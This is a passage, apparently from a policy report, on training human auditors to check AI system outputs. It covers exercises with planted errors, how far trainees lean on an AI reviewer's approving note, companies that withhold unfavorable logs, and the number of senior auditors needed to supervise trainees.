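| Compare a computer-checked proof with what the customer asked for | Recognizing a valid proof of the wrong property |
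| Review a set of documents that agree with one another but share a wrong limit | Finding evidence that the AI system did not write |
| Decide how many outputs to check for each model and task | Sampling, including work that a screening program has passed |
| Look for planted errors with and without an approving note from an AI reviewer | How much the trainee relies on the note |
| Request logs from a company that sends only the favorable ones | Recognizing gaps and using legal powers to fill them |

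Trainees should already have done the kind of work they will check. Drug laboratories find their best reviewers among analysts who have run the same test for years, and a programmer who doesn't know chemistry would be unlikely to notice a wrong impurity limit. Some exercises should forbid AI tools, because otherwise an instructor cannot tell whether the trainee or the tool found the error.

Auditors should learn the general skills first. FDA aims for new investigators to inspect US factories alone within 18 months, and an AI model may be released and retired in less time. Lessons about a particular model would suit short refresher courses, which instructors could update with errors from recent audits.

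Trainees would have to learn much of the work on real audits, so the number of senior auditors available to teach could limit the program. Suppose training takes 18 months and a senior auditor can supervise two trainees at a time. The organization with 100 auditors that needs 42 recruits a year would then need about 32 of its auditors to teach. If it halved its staff losses, it would need about 23, which is another reason to spend money on retention.

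At the end of training, instructors should give each trainee some files with planted errors and some clean ones, then count the missed errors and false alarms. Six months later, they could slip similar files into graduates' normal work without telling them which ones. If graduates caught many errors in the exam but few at work, the organization should look at deadlines and workloads before paying for more training.
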